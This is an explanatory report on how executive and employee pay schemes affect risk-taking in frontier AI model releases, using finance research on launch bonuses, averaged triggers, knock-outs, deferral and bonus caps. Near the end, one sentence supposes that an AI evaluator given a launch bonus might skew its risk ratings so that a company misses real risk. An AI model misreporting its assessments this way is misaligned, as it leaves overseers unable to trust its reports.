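The manager's shares rightly reward waiting, but only by $50. A $5 million holding in a company worth $500 billion is one part in 100,000, so by waiting the manager bears $100 of the $10 million cost of delay and avoids $150 of the $15 million in expected losses. To outweigh the deadline bonus, the manager would need about $19.6 billion of shares, roughly what each of Anthropic's co-founders held at the IPO price.

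The incentive weakens further as a company grows. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club* put Anthropic's value at about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first trading day. At that size, the delay would cost the same $5 million holding $29 and save it $43, a net gain of $14.

Hall and Knox's distinction between two measures of incentive explains how this fits with the large sums that staff can make or lose when the share price moves. The percentage of the company that someone owns matters most for decisions with a fixed dollar cost, such as using a corporate jet. The dollar value of their holding matters most for decisions whose effect grows with the size of the company, such as a reorganisation. In the example, the delay and the incident both have fixed costs, so the manager's tiny percentage is the relevant figure.

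Investors may react far more strongly than those costs would justify. If news of a delay cut the company's value by 1%, the manager would lose $50,000 on paper. If an incident cut it by 10%, the manager would lose $500,000, and reducing the chance of that loss through more testing would be worth $7,500. On these figures, the shares give the manager a strong incentive to release now. A large shareholding can therefore matter a great deal in a release decision, but whether it encourages release or delay depends on what the holder expects investors to do in the following weeks.

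### Harm that falls on other people

The manager's pay does not reflect the $5 billion of harm to the rest of society. If the harm were $50 billion, the bonus and the shares would be worth the same, unless courts or regulators made the company pay for more of the damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a typical market failure and gives the example of intimate images made with AI without the subject's consent. The victims bear much of the harm, so the developer has too little reason to prevent it.

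*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. The supplier may invest less in safety than would be best for the market as a whole, because it does not receive the full value that a safer model creates for others. Paying staff in the supplier's shares would give them the same weak incentive to improve safety.

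A company's own losses are also limited. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses research on companies that an accident could bankrupt. Since the owners would lose future profits as well as current assets, fear of a ruinous accident can make them more careful than the law requires. If running out of money through poor sales is the more pressing danger, they take less care than other models of bankruptcy predict. The research concerned accidents such as pollution, where safety brings in no revenue. Customers may pay more for a safer AI model, which weakens the comparison.

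Anthropic does not look close to either kind of bankruptcy. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, according to thezvi, and could have paid the whole $5 billion if a court had ordered it to. But it has also committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, and it cannot cancel most of those commitments. If revenue fell well short of its plans, they could make a delayed release look like a threat to the company's survival. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that owners may also expect government help after a disaster, which would reduce their losses further.

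Pay does little to discourage a release that might kill everyone. If an AI system did so, thezvi observes, "the stock and the bond perform identically". Nobody would be left to claw back a bonus or return it. A release that raised the chance of this from 0.1% to 0.2% would lower the expected value of a $200,000 bonus by only $200. The manager's wish to stay alive and protect other people is a much stronger reason to refuse than any sum in the contract.

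Smaller catastrophes could leave people alive to enforce contracts but destroy the company. Once the shares are worthless, they give the manager no reason to prefer $500 billion of harm to $5 trillion.

### When a launch bonus is the best contract

Unlike the earlier examples, a November 2026 paper supports launch bonuses in some circumstances, finding them the best way to pay product engineers and better than a share of the value they create. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies companies that test new features on real users and launch those that appear to succeed. Because the tests are noisy, a useless feature sometimes passes by chance, so an engineer who earns a bonus for each launch might test weak ideas in the hope of getting lucky.

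In the model, a new feature has one of two values. One value, the default, is known to everybody. Only the engineer knows the other, and nobody knows in advance which of the two will turn out to be true. The engineer decides whether to run a test, which costs both the engineer and the company something. The company launches the feature if the measured result exceeds a fixed threshold. It then pays:

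pay on launch = β + the larger of α*V* and −*r*

Here β is the launch bonus, *V* is the feature's long-run value to the company and α is the engineer's share of it. If *V* is negative, the engineer bears part of the loss, up to *r*. The engineer receives nothing if there is no launch. The company must offer the same contract whatever the engineer privately knows. It wants the contract that guarantees it the largest fraction of what it could have earned if it knew what the engineer knows.

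Paying the engineer a fixed share of the surplus, meaning the feature's value minus the cost of testing it, would work well if tests were perfectly accurate or if the engineer could bear unlimited losses. The engineer would then run a test only when the surplus was likely to be positive. The scheme stops working well when tests are noisy and the engineer's losses are limited, because a harmful feature can pass the test and the engineer then bears less than a full share of the damage.

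When the default value is zero, a launch bonus with no share of value is the single best contract, whatever the limit on losses. Better features pass the test more often, so a fixed bonus already rewards the engineer for good ideas. A share of value rewards them twice, through a higher chance of launch and a larger payment, and leaves less for the company. Liu and colleagues cite research on online experiments to argue that a default of zero is realistic in many settings.

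To illustrate the paper's formulas, suppose a feature has a 40% chance of being worthless and a test costs $75,000, including $11,250 for the engineer's own effort. If the test is moderately noisy, the feature is worth testing when it would be worth at least $200,000 if it turned out to have value. A launch bonus of about $29,000 leads the engineer to test exactly the features that meet this threshold. It also guarantees the company at least 92% of the surplus, compared with 85% if value were shared in proportion to costs.

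The result changes if the default value is high enough to justify a test on its own. Which contract works then depends on the limit on the engineer's losses. If the limit is high, only a pure share of value leads the engineer to run the right tests. If it is moderate, the contract must combine a share with a bonus, and if it is very low, no contract of this type works. In another version of the paper's model, the engineer may know about a much wider range of possible outcomes. A pure launch bonus then guarantees the company nothing, even if the company cares only about highly profitable features.

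None of these calculations includes harm to outsiders, because the total surplus counts only the company and the engineer. Suppose each launch in the numerical example does $50,000 of harm to other people. The engineer's pay and the company's profit stay the same, so the company keeps offering $29,000 and the engineer keeps testing features that are worth too little to justify the harm. Lowering the bonus to about $25,000 would correct this, since the engineer would then test only features with a better chance of launch. A lower bonus can therefore correct for outside harm if the harm is known and is the same for every launch, but the company has no financial reason to lower it.

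Harm from AI models is unlikely to be so uniform. In the paper, a feature that would badly damage the company usually fails the test, because the test measures the feature's value to the company. The test may miss harm to outsiders entirely. A model that is unusually good at finding security flaws may please customers and score well on every commercial measure while also being the most useful to criminals. The engineer would receive the same bonus for it as for a harmless model with equal scores, whatever the values of α and β.

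Liability law could make the company pay for the damage, which would include the damage in *V*. But a rare loss of billions of dollars would far exceed any limit on what an engineer could repay, and the range of possible outcomes would be wide. These conditions are much closer to those under which the paper finds that a pure launch bonus guarantees nothing. The model also leaves out deadlines and engineers' ability to influence the test or the threshold for launch, both of which make a launch bonus more dangerous in frontier releases.

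## How does the period over which results are measured change risk-taking?

The deadline on the $200,000 launch bonus affected the manager's choice far more than the threat of clawback did. Besides setting a deadline, the company has to decide how long the performance window lasts and whether to measure results on a single day or throughout the window.

Companies usually measure results over short periods. FCLTGlobal puts the average length of chief executives' pay plans at 1.7 years, across companies in a global share index. In 2026, Meta gave its top executives, apart from Mark Zuckerberg, options that depend on the share price meeting targets by 14 February 2028, according to Finance News Network's *Meta Offers Executives Massive Stock Option Packages*. Some options that miss this date may still vest in instalments until August 2030. At the highest target price, $3,727, four of the executives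 would each hold options worth about $626 million, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Meta's New Executive Pay Plan Ties Nearly $1 Billion to Stock Performance* (2026). Elon Musk's awards at SpaceX are unusual because they have no time limit, although he must stay at the company, The Straits Times' *SpaceX ties Musk compensation to Mars colonisation goal* reports.

Some harm from a model may take longer than two years to appear. Criminals may need time to learn how to use the model, and investigators may need more time to trace the damage back to the release.

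### Four triggers

Suppose a company gives a released model a score every day and pays the manager a bonus based on that score. The score could be the share price or a measure of how safely the model is working. (Choosing a good measure is a separate problem.) In the table, *S* is the score, *K* is the threshold for payment and *B* is a lower level that the score should never reach.

| Trigger | The company pays if | Formula |
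|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | The score is high enough on the last day | *S* on the last day ≥ *K* |
| Averaged | The average over the window is high enough | (*S*₁ + *S*₂ + … + *S*ₙ) / *n* ≥ *K* |
| Knock-out | The score never falls below the lower level | Lowest *S* in the window ≥ *B* |
| Sustained breach | The score never stays below the lower level for *d* days in a row | Longest run of days with *S* < *B* is shorter than *d* |

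Every trigger except the endpoint trigger is path-dependent, meaning that it depends on how the score moves during the window. A company would normally combine a knock-out or sustained-breach condition with an endpoint or averaged trigger, because avoiding disaster alone is rarely enough to earn a bonus.

### A late push and a late accident

Suppose a manager earns a bonus if a score meets a threshold of 110, and the company reads the score monthly for twelve months. The score stays at 100 for eleven months, then a rushed launch lifts it to 120 in the last. The manager earns the bonus under an endpoint trigger, which uses the final reading of 120, but misses it under an averaged one, because the twelve readings average 101.7. The score would have to jump to 220 in the last month to bring the average up to 110.

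Suppose instead that there is no late launch, but an incident after month nine cuts the score to 60 for the rest of the year. The endpoint is 60 and the average is 90. If the threshold is 85, the manager loses the bonus under the endpoint trigger but keeps it under the averaged one. So while averaging deters a last-minute push, it also weakens the penalty for harm that occurs late in the year.

The same thing can happen with share prices. Bernard, Boyle and Chen (2011), in *Suboptimality of Asian Executive Indexed Options*, give the example of a share that stands at $100, $75, $120 and finally $80. An ordinary option to buy at $90 ends up worthless. An option on the average price pays $2.12, even though the price has just fallen by a third. (They use the geometric average, which multiplies the four prices and takes the fourth root.)

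The general rule is simple. If the score falls by *L* after a fraction *u* of the window has passed, and stays down, the average falls by:

(1 − *u*) × *L*

In the example, *L* is 40 and *u* is three-quarters, so the average falls by 10. With a threshold of 85, the average can fall by up to 15 before the manager loses the bonus, so a 40-point drop loses the manager the bonus only if it comes in the first seven and a half months. In about the last 55 days of the year, the score could fall to zero and the manager would still get the bonus.

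If harm takes three years to appear, a one-year window misses it under either an endpoint or an averaged trigger, because the company pays the bonus long before the score falls. A four-year window that opens on the day of release includes the harm. An endpoint trigger then counts the whole drop in the score, but an averaged trigger counts only a quarter of it and would need a six-year window to count half.

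A company could instead require both the endpoint and the average to reach the threshold. The manager would then miss the bonus in both twelve-month examples. The company would still need a long window, but it could both discourage a late push and count late harm.

Staff who sell their shares gradually can receive an average price even without a formal trigger based on one. An Anthropic employee whose preset plan sells the same number of shares every month for a year receives roughly the average price for that year. If a launch raises the price in the last month, they gain on only a twelfth of the shares. But if an accident lowers it in month ten, they have already sold three-quarters of the shares before the fall.

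### Cancelling the bonus after an accident

A knock-out condition prevents a high average from making up for a sharp drop in the score. Suppose the company keeps the average score needed for the bonus at 85 but cancels the bonus if the score ever falls below 70. The manager would then lose the whole bonus because of the incident after month nine, even though the average was 90.

This can be harsh on a team whose score drops to 69 for a day because of a faulty test, or one that deals with a real problem quickly and well. A sustained-breach condition allows for both cases by cancelling the bonus only after, say, thirty days in a row below 70. The table applies each contract to the late incident, first with no recovery and then with a full recovery after twenty days.

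| Contract | Score stays at 60 | Score returns to 100 after twenty days |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint of at least 85 | No bonus | Bonus |
| Average of at least 85 | Bonus | Bonus |
| Average of at least 85, with a knock-out at 70 | No bonus | No bonus |
| Average of at least 85, cancelled after thirty days in a row below 70 | No bonus | Bonus |

Unlike a plain knock-out, the thirty-day rule gives the team a reason to repair the damage. But it works poorly for harm that nobody can reverse. If thieves use a model to steal medical records, the company might block the method within a week and see the score recover, even though the thieves still have the records.

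Both conditions also create new problems. After a knock-out, the manager has no bonus left to lose. In the example, this happens with three months of the window remaining, so for those months the bonus gives the manager no reason to prevent a second accident or to stop the score falling from 60 to 20. The company could reduce this problem by cancelling only part of the bonus for each month the score is below 70, or by starting a new window soon after the incident.

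A knock-out also gives the manager a motive to hide the incident. Suppose the bonus is $200,000 and the company has a probability *q* of discovering an incident that the manager conceals. Reporting it means losing the bonus for certain, while hiding it preserves a 1 − *q* chance of being paid. To make honesty the better choice financially, the company needs an extra penalty for concealment of more than:

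$200,000 × (1 − *q*) / *q*

The penalty has to exceed $200,000 if the company discovers half of all hidden incidents, and $800,000 if it discovers a fifth. A knock-out therefore works best for events the manager cannot hide, such as a public outage, and worst for a failed internal test that only a few people know about.

The averaged trigger has a milder form of the same fault, because it rewards managers for reporting incidents late. If an incident comes to light after month three and cuts the score by 40 points, the average falls to 70 and the manager loses the bonus. If the manager hides the incident until the end of month eight, the average is about 87 and the company pays the bonus.

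A team can get around a sustained-breach rule with brief repairs. It could leave the score at 60 for 29 days, raise it to 71 for one day with a temporary fix, and then let it fall again. If it repeated this for ninety days, the score would be below 70 on 87 of them without breaking the thirty-day rule. Counting the total number of days below 70, instead of the longest run, would prevent this. But a team that had used up its thirty days would then have no time left to repair anything, which would bring back the faults of the knock-out.

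In *Performance Regularity*, Bernard and Le Courtois (2012) also propose a class of executive options based on regular performance, meant to give boards more control over managers' investment choices. Rewarding steadiness might discourage managers from pushing for results late in the period or making only short-lived repairs. It could also make them reluctant to report anything that would disturb a smooth record.

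### Where the 42% comes from

The best-known argument for averaging is that it makes pay less volatile. It follows from the rule about late changes. Suppose the score starts at a known value, *S*₀, and changes each month by a random amount, *X*, which is zero on average, has variance σ² and does not depend on earlier changes. Statisticians call this a random walk. After twelve months the endpoint is:

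*S*₀ + *X*₁ + *X*₂ + … + *X*₁₂

Its variance is 12σ², since the variances of independent changes add up. The average contains the same changes with different weights. The change in month one affects all twelve readings and the change in month twelve affects only one, so the average is:

*S*₀ + (12/12)*X*₁ + (11/12)*X*₂ + … + (1/12)*X*₁₂

To find its variance, square each weight, add up the squares and multiply by σ². The result is about 4.5σ², or 38% of the endpoint's variance. With *n* readings instead of twelve, the ratio is:

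(*n* + 1)(2*n* + 1) / 6*n*²

As the readings become more frequent, the variance of their average approaches one third of the endpoint's variance. Volatility is the square root of variance, so the average's volatility approaches 1/√3, or about 58%, of the endpoint's, a reduction of 42%. With monthly readings, the reduction is 39%.

This result assumes that the measure follows a random walk. Share prices roughly do, if the calculation uses percentage changes and a geometric average. A safety score might not. For example, it might stay flat for years and then collapse in a day. If the collapse is equally likely at any time in the averaging window, the average will reflect half of it in expectation. If harm tends to appear late, the average will reflect less than half, and volatility will be lower partly because the average underweights the losses that matter most.

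### Does steadier pay make managers more careful?

Tian (2013), in *Ironing out the kinks in executive compensation*, uses the 42% figure to argue that companies should replace ordinary stock options with options on the average share price, called Asian options. Chen (2011), in *Suboptimality of Asian Executive Options*, describes the model behind this proposal. In this model, an executive who dislikes risk has a fixed salary and some options, which they cannot sell or hedge. Tian calculates the guaranteed sum that the executive would value as highly as the whole package, and then how much this sum changes when the share price moves.

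For the same cost to the company, executives in the model value averaged options more highly than ordinary ones, and also gain more from a rise in the share price. An unscrupulous executive would find the payout harder to manipulate, because a brief jump in the price barely moves the average. Tian also finds that averaging improves indexed options, which reward executives only for beating a benchmark. (Indexing by itself may not achieve much. Vik applied it to options that the largest S&P 500 companies granted between 2010 and 2014, and found that the benefits were typically small.)

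After adjusting for the cost of the options, Tian finds that averaging has "little impact" on the incentive to take risk, so managers would not necessarily take 42% less risk. One reason for the small impact is that an averaged option is cheaper, so the company can grant more of them for the same money.

In a later model, averaging can even increase risk-taking. Glória, Dias and colleagues (2024), in *The interaction between equity-based compensation and debt in managerial risk choices*, study a manager who chooses how volatile an indebted company's value will be over five years. The company's value is highest when volatility is 38%. They compare the volatility the manager chooses when holding ordinary options with the volatility the manager chooses when those are replaced by enough averaged options to leave the manager equally well off.

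| Manager | Volatility chosen with ordinary options | Volatility chosen with averaged options |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to risk | 58.2% | 53.7% |
| Moderate dislike of risk, no company shares | 45.0% | 41.9% |
| Moderate dislike of risk, some company shares | 32.3% | 34.5% |
| Strong dislike of risk, some company shares | 22.2% | 23.0% |

In all four cases, averaging moves the manager closer to 38%. Managers who were taking too much risk for the company take less, and those who were too cautious take more, because averaged options make their own wealth safer. Glória and colleagues present this as an advantage, which it is for the company.

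Averaging may not be good for the public. Many staff at Anthropic have most of their wealth in its shares, so they probably resemble the cautious managers in the table. If a release could harm outsiders, the best level of risk for the public is lower than the best level for the company, and averaging would move these employees further from the public's best level. For a new recruit with options and few shares, averaging would help. The effect is modest in either case, and the model concerns the volatility of a whole company, so it gives no direct estimate for a single release.

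### Averages that go stale

Seven years after recommending averaging, Tian identified another weakness in it. The longer an averaging window has been open, the less a new event can change the average. In month eleven of the twelve-month example, the manager has almost no financial reason to care what happens to the score.

The problem is larger for executive stock options, which usually last ten years. *Enhancing managerial equity incentives with moving average payoffs* (Tian, 2020) compares averaged and ordinary options over their whole life, whereas the earlier paper compared them only on the day of the grant. Averaged options lose most of their advantage within two years, roughly match ordinary options for about another two, and then give weaker incentives. Executives typically exercise their options after about six years, when averaged options have already been weaker for a while.

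The proposed remedy is a moving average that covers only a recent period, such as the past year. If the share price rises by 20% for one month six years into an option's life, the average since the grant rises by less than 0.3%, while a one-year moving average rises by 1.7%. Tian finds that moving-average options maintain roughly the same incentives as ordinary options throughout their life and remain much harder to manipulate.

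A moving average also captures late harm better. Suppose a model is released at the start of a four-year window, and an incident three years later cuts the score from 100 to 60. The average over all four years is 90, but the average over the final year is 60, which reflects the whole drop. If there is no incident and the manager pushes the score up to 120 in the last month, the final-year average is only 101.7. A long wait followed by a one-year average would therefore handle both of the earlier examples. It would still miss most of the damage from an incident in the last few weeks, and all the damage from one in year five.

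The holder of an option can usually decide when to exercise it, and a moving average makes that right more valuable after bad news. If an accident cuts the share price from $100 to $60 overnight, the one-year average the next morning is still almost $100. An employee with a vested moving-average option could exercise it that day and receive nearly the full payout, while an ordinary option would pay out based on the $60 price. To prevent this, a company using moving averages to discourage risky releases would have to fix the payment date in advance.

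*Paying for Long-Term Performance* (Bebchuk and Fried, 2010) examines the wider problem of tying equity to long-term results instead of short-term gains that may prove illusory. Tian lists Bebchuk and Fried among the advocates of averaging. Most of Anthropic's RSUs have a simpler long-term element, a service condition that takes four years to satisfy, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. This keeps employees exposed to the share price while they wait, but an employee who helps release a model in the fourth year may be free of most of that exposure within months.

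### Is averaging a waste of money?

Chen raises a different objection, that a company could give its executives the same chances of the same payouts for less money. Investors value a dollar more when share prices are low than when they are high, so a promise to pay in bad times costs more. An averaged option sometimes pays out after the share price has fallen, as in the example with the final price of $80. Rearranging the payouts so that the largest always come when the final share price is highest keeps their probabilities the same but makes the package cheaper.

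The result is an option whose payout depends only on the final share price, raised to the power of 1/√3. The exponent reduces the effect of price changes so that the payouts vary exactly as much as the averaged option's. Chen proves that this option costs less than the averaged one whenever investors expect the share to earn more than the interest rate. Chen assumes constant volatility and interest rates, a market without trading costs, and people who care only about how likely each level of final wealth is.

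For a one-year option on a $100 share, Chen prices the endpoint version at $6.90 and the averaged option at $9.26, which would make the endpoint version a quarter cheaper. The $9.26 figure appears to be an error. With the same inputs, Chen's own formula gives $7.15, which fits the proof that the two prices are equal when the expected return equals the interest rate. At $7.15, the endpoint version is only about 3.5% cheaper.

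The cheaper option would also be a poor way to save money if the aim is to discourage a last-minute push. Suppose the share price stays at $100 for eleven months and a rushed launch then lifts it to $120. With an exercise price of $100, an ordinary option pays $20, the cheaper option about $10.63, and the averaged option about $1.53. The cheaper and averaged options have the same probability of each payoff only if nobody interferes with the share price, and a manager who controls a release date can interfere with it. Chen leaves the effect on incentives to later research, but suggests that the cheaper option keeps some of the benefits of averaging, as it does in this example.

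The advantage reverses when the harm comes late. If an accident after month nine cuts the share price to $60, and the exercise price is $85, the averaged option still pays about $3 while the cheaper one pays nothing. So the objection is partly right for a company that worries more about late accidents than about rushed launches, though the 25-cent saving has little to do with why.

### Fund managers who are missing their bonus

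Most of the work on triggers is theoretical. *Outcomes, Risk Taking and Incentives* (Bienz, Bonelli and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies with access to real bonus contracts. It covers 37 fund managers at four firms in Norway between 2011 and 2015. The researchers knew the exact bonus formulas, so they could work out which managers would have earned no bonus if the measurement period had ended mid-year.

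Three of the firms based bonuses mainly on the information ratio:

information ratio = (fund's return − benchmark's return) / tracking error

Tracking error measures risk by how much the gap between the fund's return and its benchmark's return varies. A manager who doubles every bet against the benchmark doubles both the excess return and the tracking error, so the ratio between them stays the same. Simply making bigger bets is therefore a poor way to earn the bonus.

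The main test used 1,212 observations from these three firms. Managers below the bonus threshold in June did worse over the rest of the year than they did in other years.

| Change from June to the end of the year | Effect of being below the threshold in June | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|
| Information ratio | 0.21 lower | 10% level |
| Return compared with the benchmark | 1.4 percentage points lower | 10% level |
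| Tracking error | Almost no change | Not significant |

The information ratio fell by about 40% of its usual variation over those months, and it fell more for managers who were further below the threshold. Bienz and colleagues conclude that these managers tried to raise their returns and made things worse. That is plausible, but they observed results, not intentions. A manager whose strategy did not suit the market that year could do badly in both halves without changing anything. Only about 8% of the mid-year observations were below the threshold, so the estimates are also based on a small number of bad years.

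The absence of extra risk is more surprising, because Bienz and colleagues cite two studies from the 1990s in which funds that had fallen behind by midyear took more risk in the second half. The Norwegian contracts may explain the difference. They adjusted for risk and had no sudden jumps in the size of the bonus, and two of the three firms measured results over two or three years. The funds' own rules also often capped tracking error.

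The study cannot show which of these features mattered. Each firm kept the same bonus scheme throughout, so it cannot separate the effect of a longer window from the effects of other differences between the firms. The fourth firm paid bonuses out of its own profits, with no adjustment for risk. There are signs that its managers took more risk, but a comparison with a single firm is weak evidence.

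An AI company would find it hard to copy the most promising part of these contracts. A fund can calculate its tracking error every day from market prices, but AI companies have no comparable daily measure of the chance that a released model will help someone cause a disaster. A score for a release would therefore probably include the gains and leave out much of the risk. Staff about to miss a bonus would then have more to gain from a gamble than the Norwegian managers did. If the pressure also makes people work less well, as the study suggests, a team behind schedule may test its model badly without deciding to take a risk.

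The Norwegian firms had one more safeguard against late losses. Under European rules, they paid only half of each bonus at once and the rest over the next three years. They could cancel the unpaid part after serious underperformance, but they very rarely did.

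## Did deferral, clawback and bonus caps make bankers take less risk?

European banks have had deferral rules like the Norwegian firms' since soon after the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, a banker could collect a large bonus on one year's profits and keep it even if the same deals later lost money. Regulators came to believe that this had encouraged reckless lending and trading. In 2009 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, published principles under which bonuses should reflect the risks behind the profits, and part of each bonus should be deferred until those risks had time to appear. The EU introduced deferral rules in 2010 and a bonus cap in 2013 (Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner, *Effectiveness and (In)Efficiencies of Compensation Regulation*, 2018).

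### The rules in the EU and the UK

The rules apply to "material risk takers", the staff whose decisions can significantly affect a bank's risk. The EU cap limits their variable pay (bonuses and other pay that depends on results) to 100% of their fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders approve. The cap still applied to EU banks in October 2025, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Removing Limits on Bankers’ Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (2025).

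The UK adopted the bonus cap as an EU member and removed it on 31 October 2023. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, said the cap had not limited total pay but had pushed up salaries and allowances, which a bank cannot claw back when misconduct comes to light. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which removed the cap jointly with the PRA, wanted more of each banker's pay to be subject to tools such as deferral and malus, according to its *PS23/15* (2023).

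Two years later the regulators also shortened deferral. The PRA's *PS21/25* (2025) sets out the new rules, and the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* describes some of the old ones.

| UK rule | Before | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on variable pay | 100% or 200% of fixed pay, until October 2023 | None |
| Shortest deferral for higher-paid senior managers | Seven years | Four years |
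| Amount deferred from a £1 million bonus | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| When deferred pay starts to vest | Year three, for some senior roles | Gradually from the date of the award |
| Extra holding period for deferred shares | Six to twelve months | None |

Banks may also apply the shorter deferral to unvested bonuses from earlier years. A banker who took a risk in 2023, expecting to wait seven years for part of the bonus, may now receive it much sooner. Deferral discourages risk-taking only if people expect the company to keep to it, and here regulators let banks shorten it after awarding the bonuses.

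### What a company buys by waiting

Deferral buys information. When a company pays a bonus at once, it knows little about whether the work was safe, and it learns more the longer it waits. Suppose a release has caused harm that will surface after three years on average, and that the chance of discovery is the same in every month until then (an exponential distribution). The probability that the harm has surfaced after *t* years is:

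1 − e^(−*t*/3)

People also value money less the later it arrives, so the table applies an assumed discount of 10% a year to a manager's future pay.

| Wait | Harm that has surfaced | Value today of a $200,000 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 28% | $182,000 |
| 4 years | 74% | $137,000 |
| 7 years | 90% | $103,000 |
| 10 years | 96% | $77,000 |

A manager who could get $200,000 now from another employer would want about $293,000 to wait four years for the money. If the company discounts future payments by only 5% a year, that promise costs it $241,000 today, so it pays $41,000 extra to wait for the information.

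Banks' experience roughly matches the four-year figure. The PRA found that firms had discovered 70% of recent adverse outcomes within four years of the decision that caused them, but less than half within three. More than a fifth were therefore found in the fourth year, which is why the regulators rejected a request for a three-year minimum. The share that takes longer than four years is probably higher than 30%, because the analysis could not count problems that nobody had found yet.

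Gradual vesting weakens the protection. Suppose a UK bank defers 40% of a bonus and releases a quarter of that each year. Under the exponential assumption, the bank will hold an average of only about 21% of the whole bonus when the harm surfaces, including cases in which it holds nothing. It would have to use clawback to recover the rest.

*Only Time Will Tell* (Inderst and Opp, 2019) works out the best time to pay someone whose hidden action has lasting effects. In its model, an employee chooses once between careful and careless work, and evidence about that choice arrives over time. The employer can pay a bonus at any date but cannot fine the employee, who is more impatient than the employer.

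An example shows the trade-off. Suppose careful testing costs a manager effort worth $100,000 to them. A careless release always causes an incident, which surfaces after three years on average, and a careful one never does. The company pays a bonus on a fixed date if no incident has surfaced by then. With the same discount rates as before, these are the smallest bonuses that make careful testing worth the manager's while:

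| Payment date | Bonus required | Cost to the company today |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | $388,000 | $370,000 |
| After 4 years | $199,000 | $164,000 |
| After 6 years | $205,000 | $153,000 |
| After 10 years | $269,000 | $165,000 |

A bonus paid after one year has to be large because a careless manager would still collect it 72% of the time. After about six years, the cost of making an impatient manager wait longer exceeds the value of the extra information.

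Inderst and Opp prove that if the employee is indifferent to risk, the best contract never needs more than two payment dates. The company pays on a given date only if the evidence of careful work is as strong as it could be by then. When the employee has poor alternatives, one date is enough. When a good outside offer forces the company to pay more, an early payment can help match the offer while a later one rewards care. A risk-averse employee prefers payments spread over more dates, and the standard the employee must meet for the same payment should rise over time.

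Better outside offers also shorten the best average wait. In the example, a manager who would refuse any bonus worth less than $353,000 today already has enough at stake to work carefully for a bonus deferred by one year. The model is therefore a reason to keep deferral short when companies compete hard for staff, as AI companies do. But it assumes the employer knows how quickly evidence will arrive, which no AI company can know for a new kind of harm.

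### Why longer deferral may leave risk unchanged

In *Bonus Caps, Deferrals, and Bankers' Risk-Taking*, Jokivuolle, Keppo and Yuan (2016) study a different form of deferral, in which the bank adds up several years of earnings before it pays a bonus. The banker receives a fixed fraction of earnings when they are positive and nothing when earnings are negative, so each bonus works like an option on the bank's earnings.

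Suppose the fraction is 10%. A safe strategy earns $40 million every year. A risky one is equally likely to earn $140 million or lose $60 million, so it also averages $40 million a year. The table shows the banker's expected bonuses over two years.

| Bonus terms | Safe strategy | Risky strategy | Gain from choosing risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid every year | $8 million | $14 million | $6 million |
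| Paid once, on two years' combined earnings | $8 million | $11 million | $3 million |
| Paid every year, capped at $10 million | $8 million | $10 million | $2 million |
| Paid every year, capped at $5 million | $8 million | $5 million | −$3 million |

Combining the two years halves the gain from risk, because a loss in one year can offset a profit in the other. The banker still earns more by taking risk. A cap reverses the incentive only when it is tight enough to remove most of the reward for a very good year.

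Changing a bank's level of risk takes effort and money, so a banker who is already taking a lot of risk will not reduce it just because risk has become less rewarding than before. They need a positive reason to reduce it, which a tight cap provides and a longer earning period does not.

Jokivuolle and colleagues applied the model to 85 American banks, using chief executives' pay from 2004 to 2006. They assumed that each chief executive was content with the bank's risk at the end of 2006, and used this to work out how hard that risk must have been to change. In the model, capping bonuses at the level of salary reduced the volatility of earnings by 13% on average, and by 8% to 20% depending on how they modelled this difficulty. Basing bonuses on two or five years of earnings had no effect.

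The effect varied widely around the average, from no reduction in risk at some banks to the elimination of all risk at others. Among the ten riskiest banks, the cap had almost no effect. That result depends heavily on the assumption that reducing risk costs as much as increasing it, and nobody has measured the true cost. If reducing risk were free, the cap would have a strong effect at most of those ten banks.

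The model also leaves out malus and clawback, although the paper concludes that deferral with these features seems ineffective. In the two-year example, if the bank used malus to cancel the whole bonus after a loss in either year, the risky strategy would pay $28 million one time in four and nothing otherwise. That averages $7 million, less than the $8 million from playing safe. The result is therefore good evidence against relying on a longer earning period alone, but much weaker evidence against deferral with a real threat of cancellation.

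### Loan officers and laboratory volunteers

*Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper) reports an experiment with 206 loan officers from Indian banks, who typically had ten years' experience. The officers made more than 14,000 decisions on real applications for small-business loans. The lender had already processed these applications, so the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid and could base the officers' pay on that.

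The researchers randomly assigned each officer a pay scheme. The basic scheme paid 20 rupees for approving a loan that the borrower repaid, 10 for rejecting an application and nothing for approving a loan that went bad. Under a stronger scheme, approving bad loans reduced the officer's pay. A third scheme paid for every approval, like a launch bonus.

Under the stronger scheme, officers were 11 percentage points less likely to approve a bad loan, and profit per approved loan rose by $149 to $176, about 3% of the typical loan. Officers paid for every approval approved about 8 percentage points more loans, including many more bad ones. They also rated applicants as safer, even though the ratings did not affect their pay. (The paper reports the largest effect as 0.3 standard deviations in its introduction and 0.16 in its results.) Cole and colleagues could not tell whether officers fooled themselves,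 looked less carefully or wanted their ratings to match their approvals. An AI evaluator with a launch bonus might do the same for any of these reasons, and a company that relied on the evaluator's risk scores would miss the problem.

In some sessions the officers had to wait 90 days for their performance pay, and their effort in checking applications fell by 5% to 14%. When each extra section of a file cost 3 rupees to read, officers on the stronger scheme who were paid at once bought 1.2 more sections per application than those on the basic scheme. Those who had to wait bought about half a section fewer.

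A manager who discounts future pay by 10% a year would value a payment only about 2% less if it came 90 days later, so the officers reacted more strongly than ordinary impatience would suggest. They may have needed the money or doubted that it would arrive.

The experiment measured the drawback of deferral without its main benefit, because the outcome of every loan was already known and the 90-day wait gave the researchers no new information. Officers paid for every approval did choose more profitable loans when they had to wait for the money. Deferral seems to weaken whatever a bonus encourages, whether that is careful checking or hasty approval. A company could get some of the benefit of deferring a launch bonus by making the bonus smaller.

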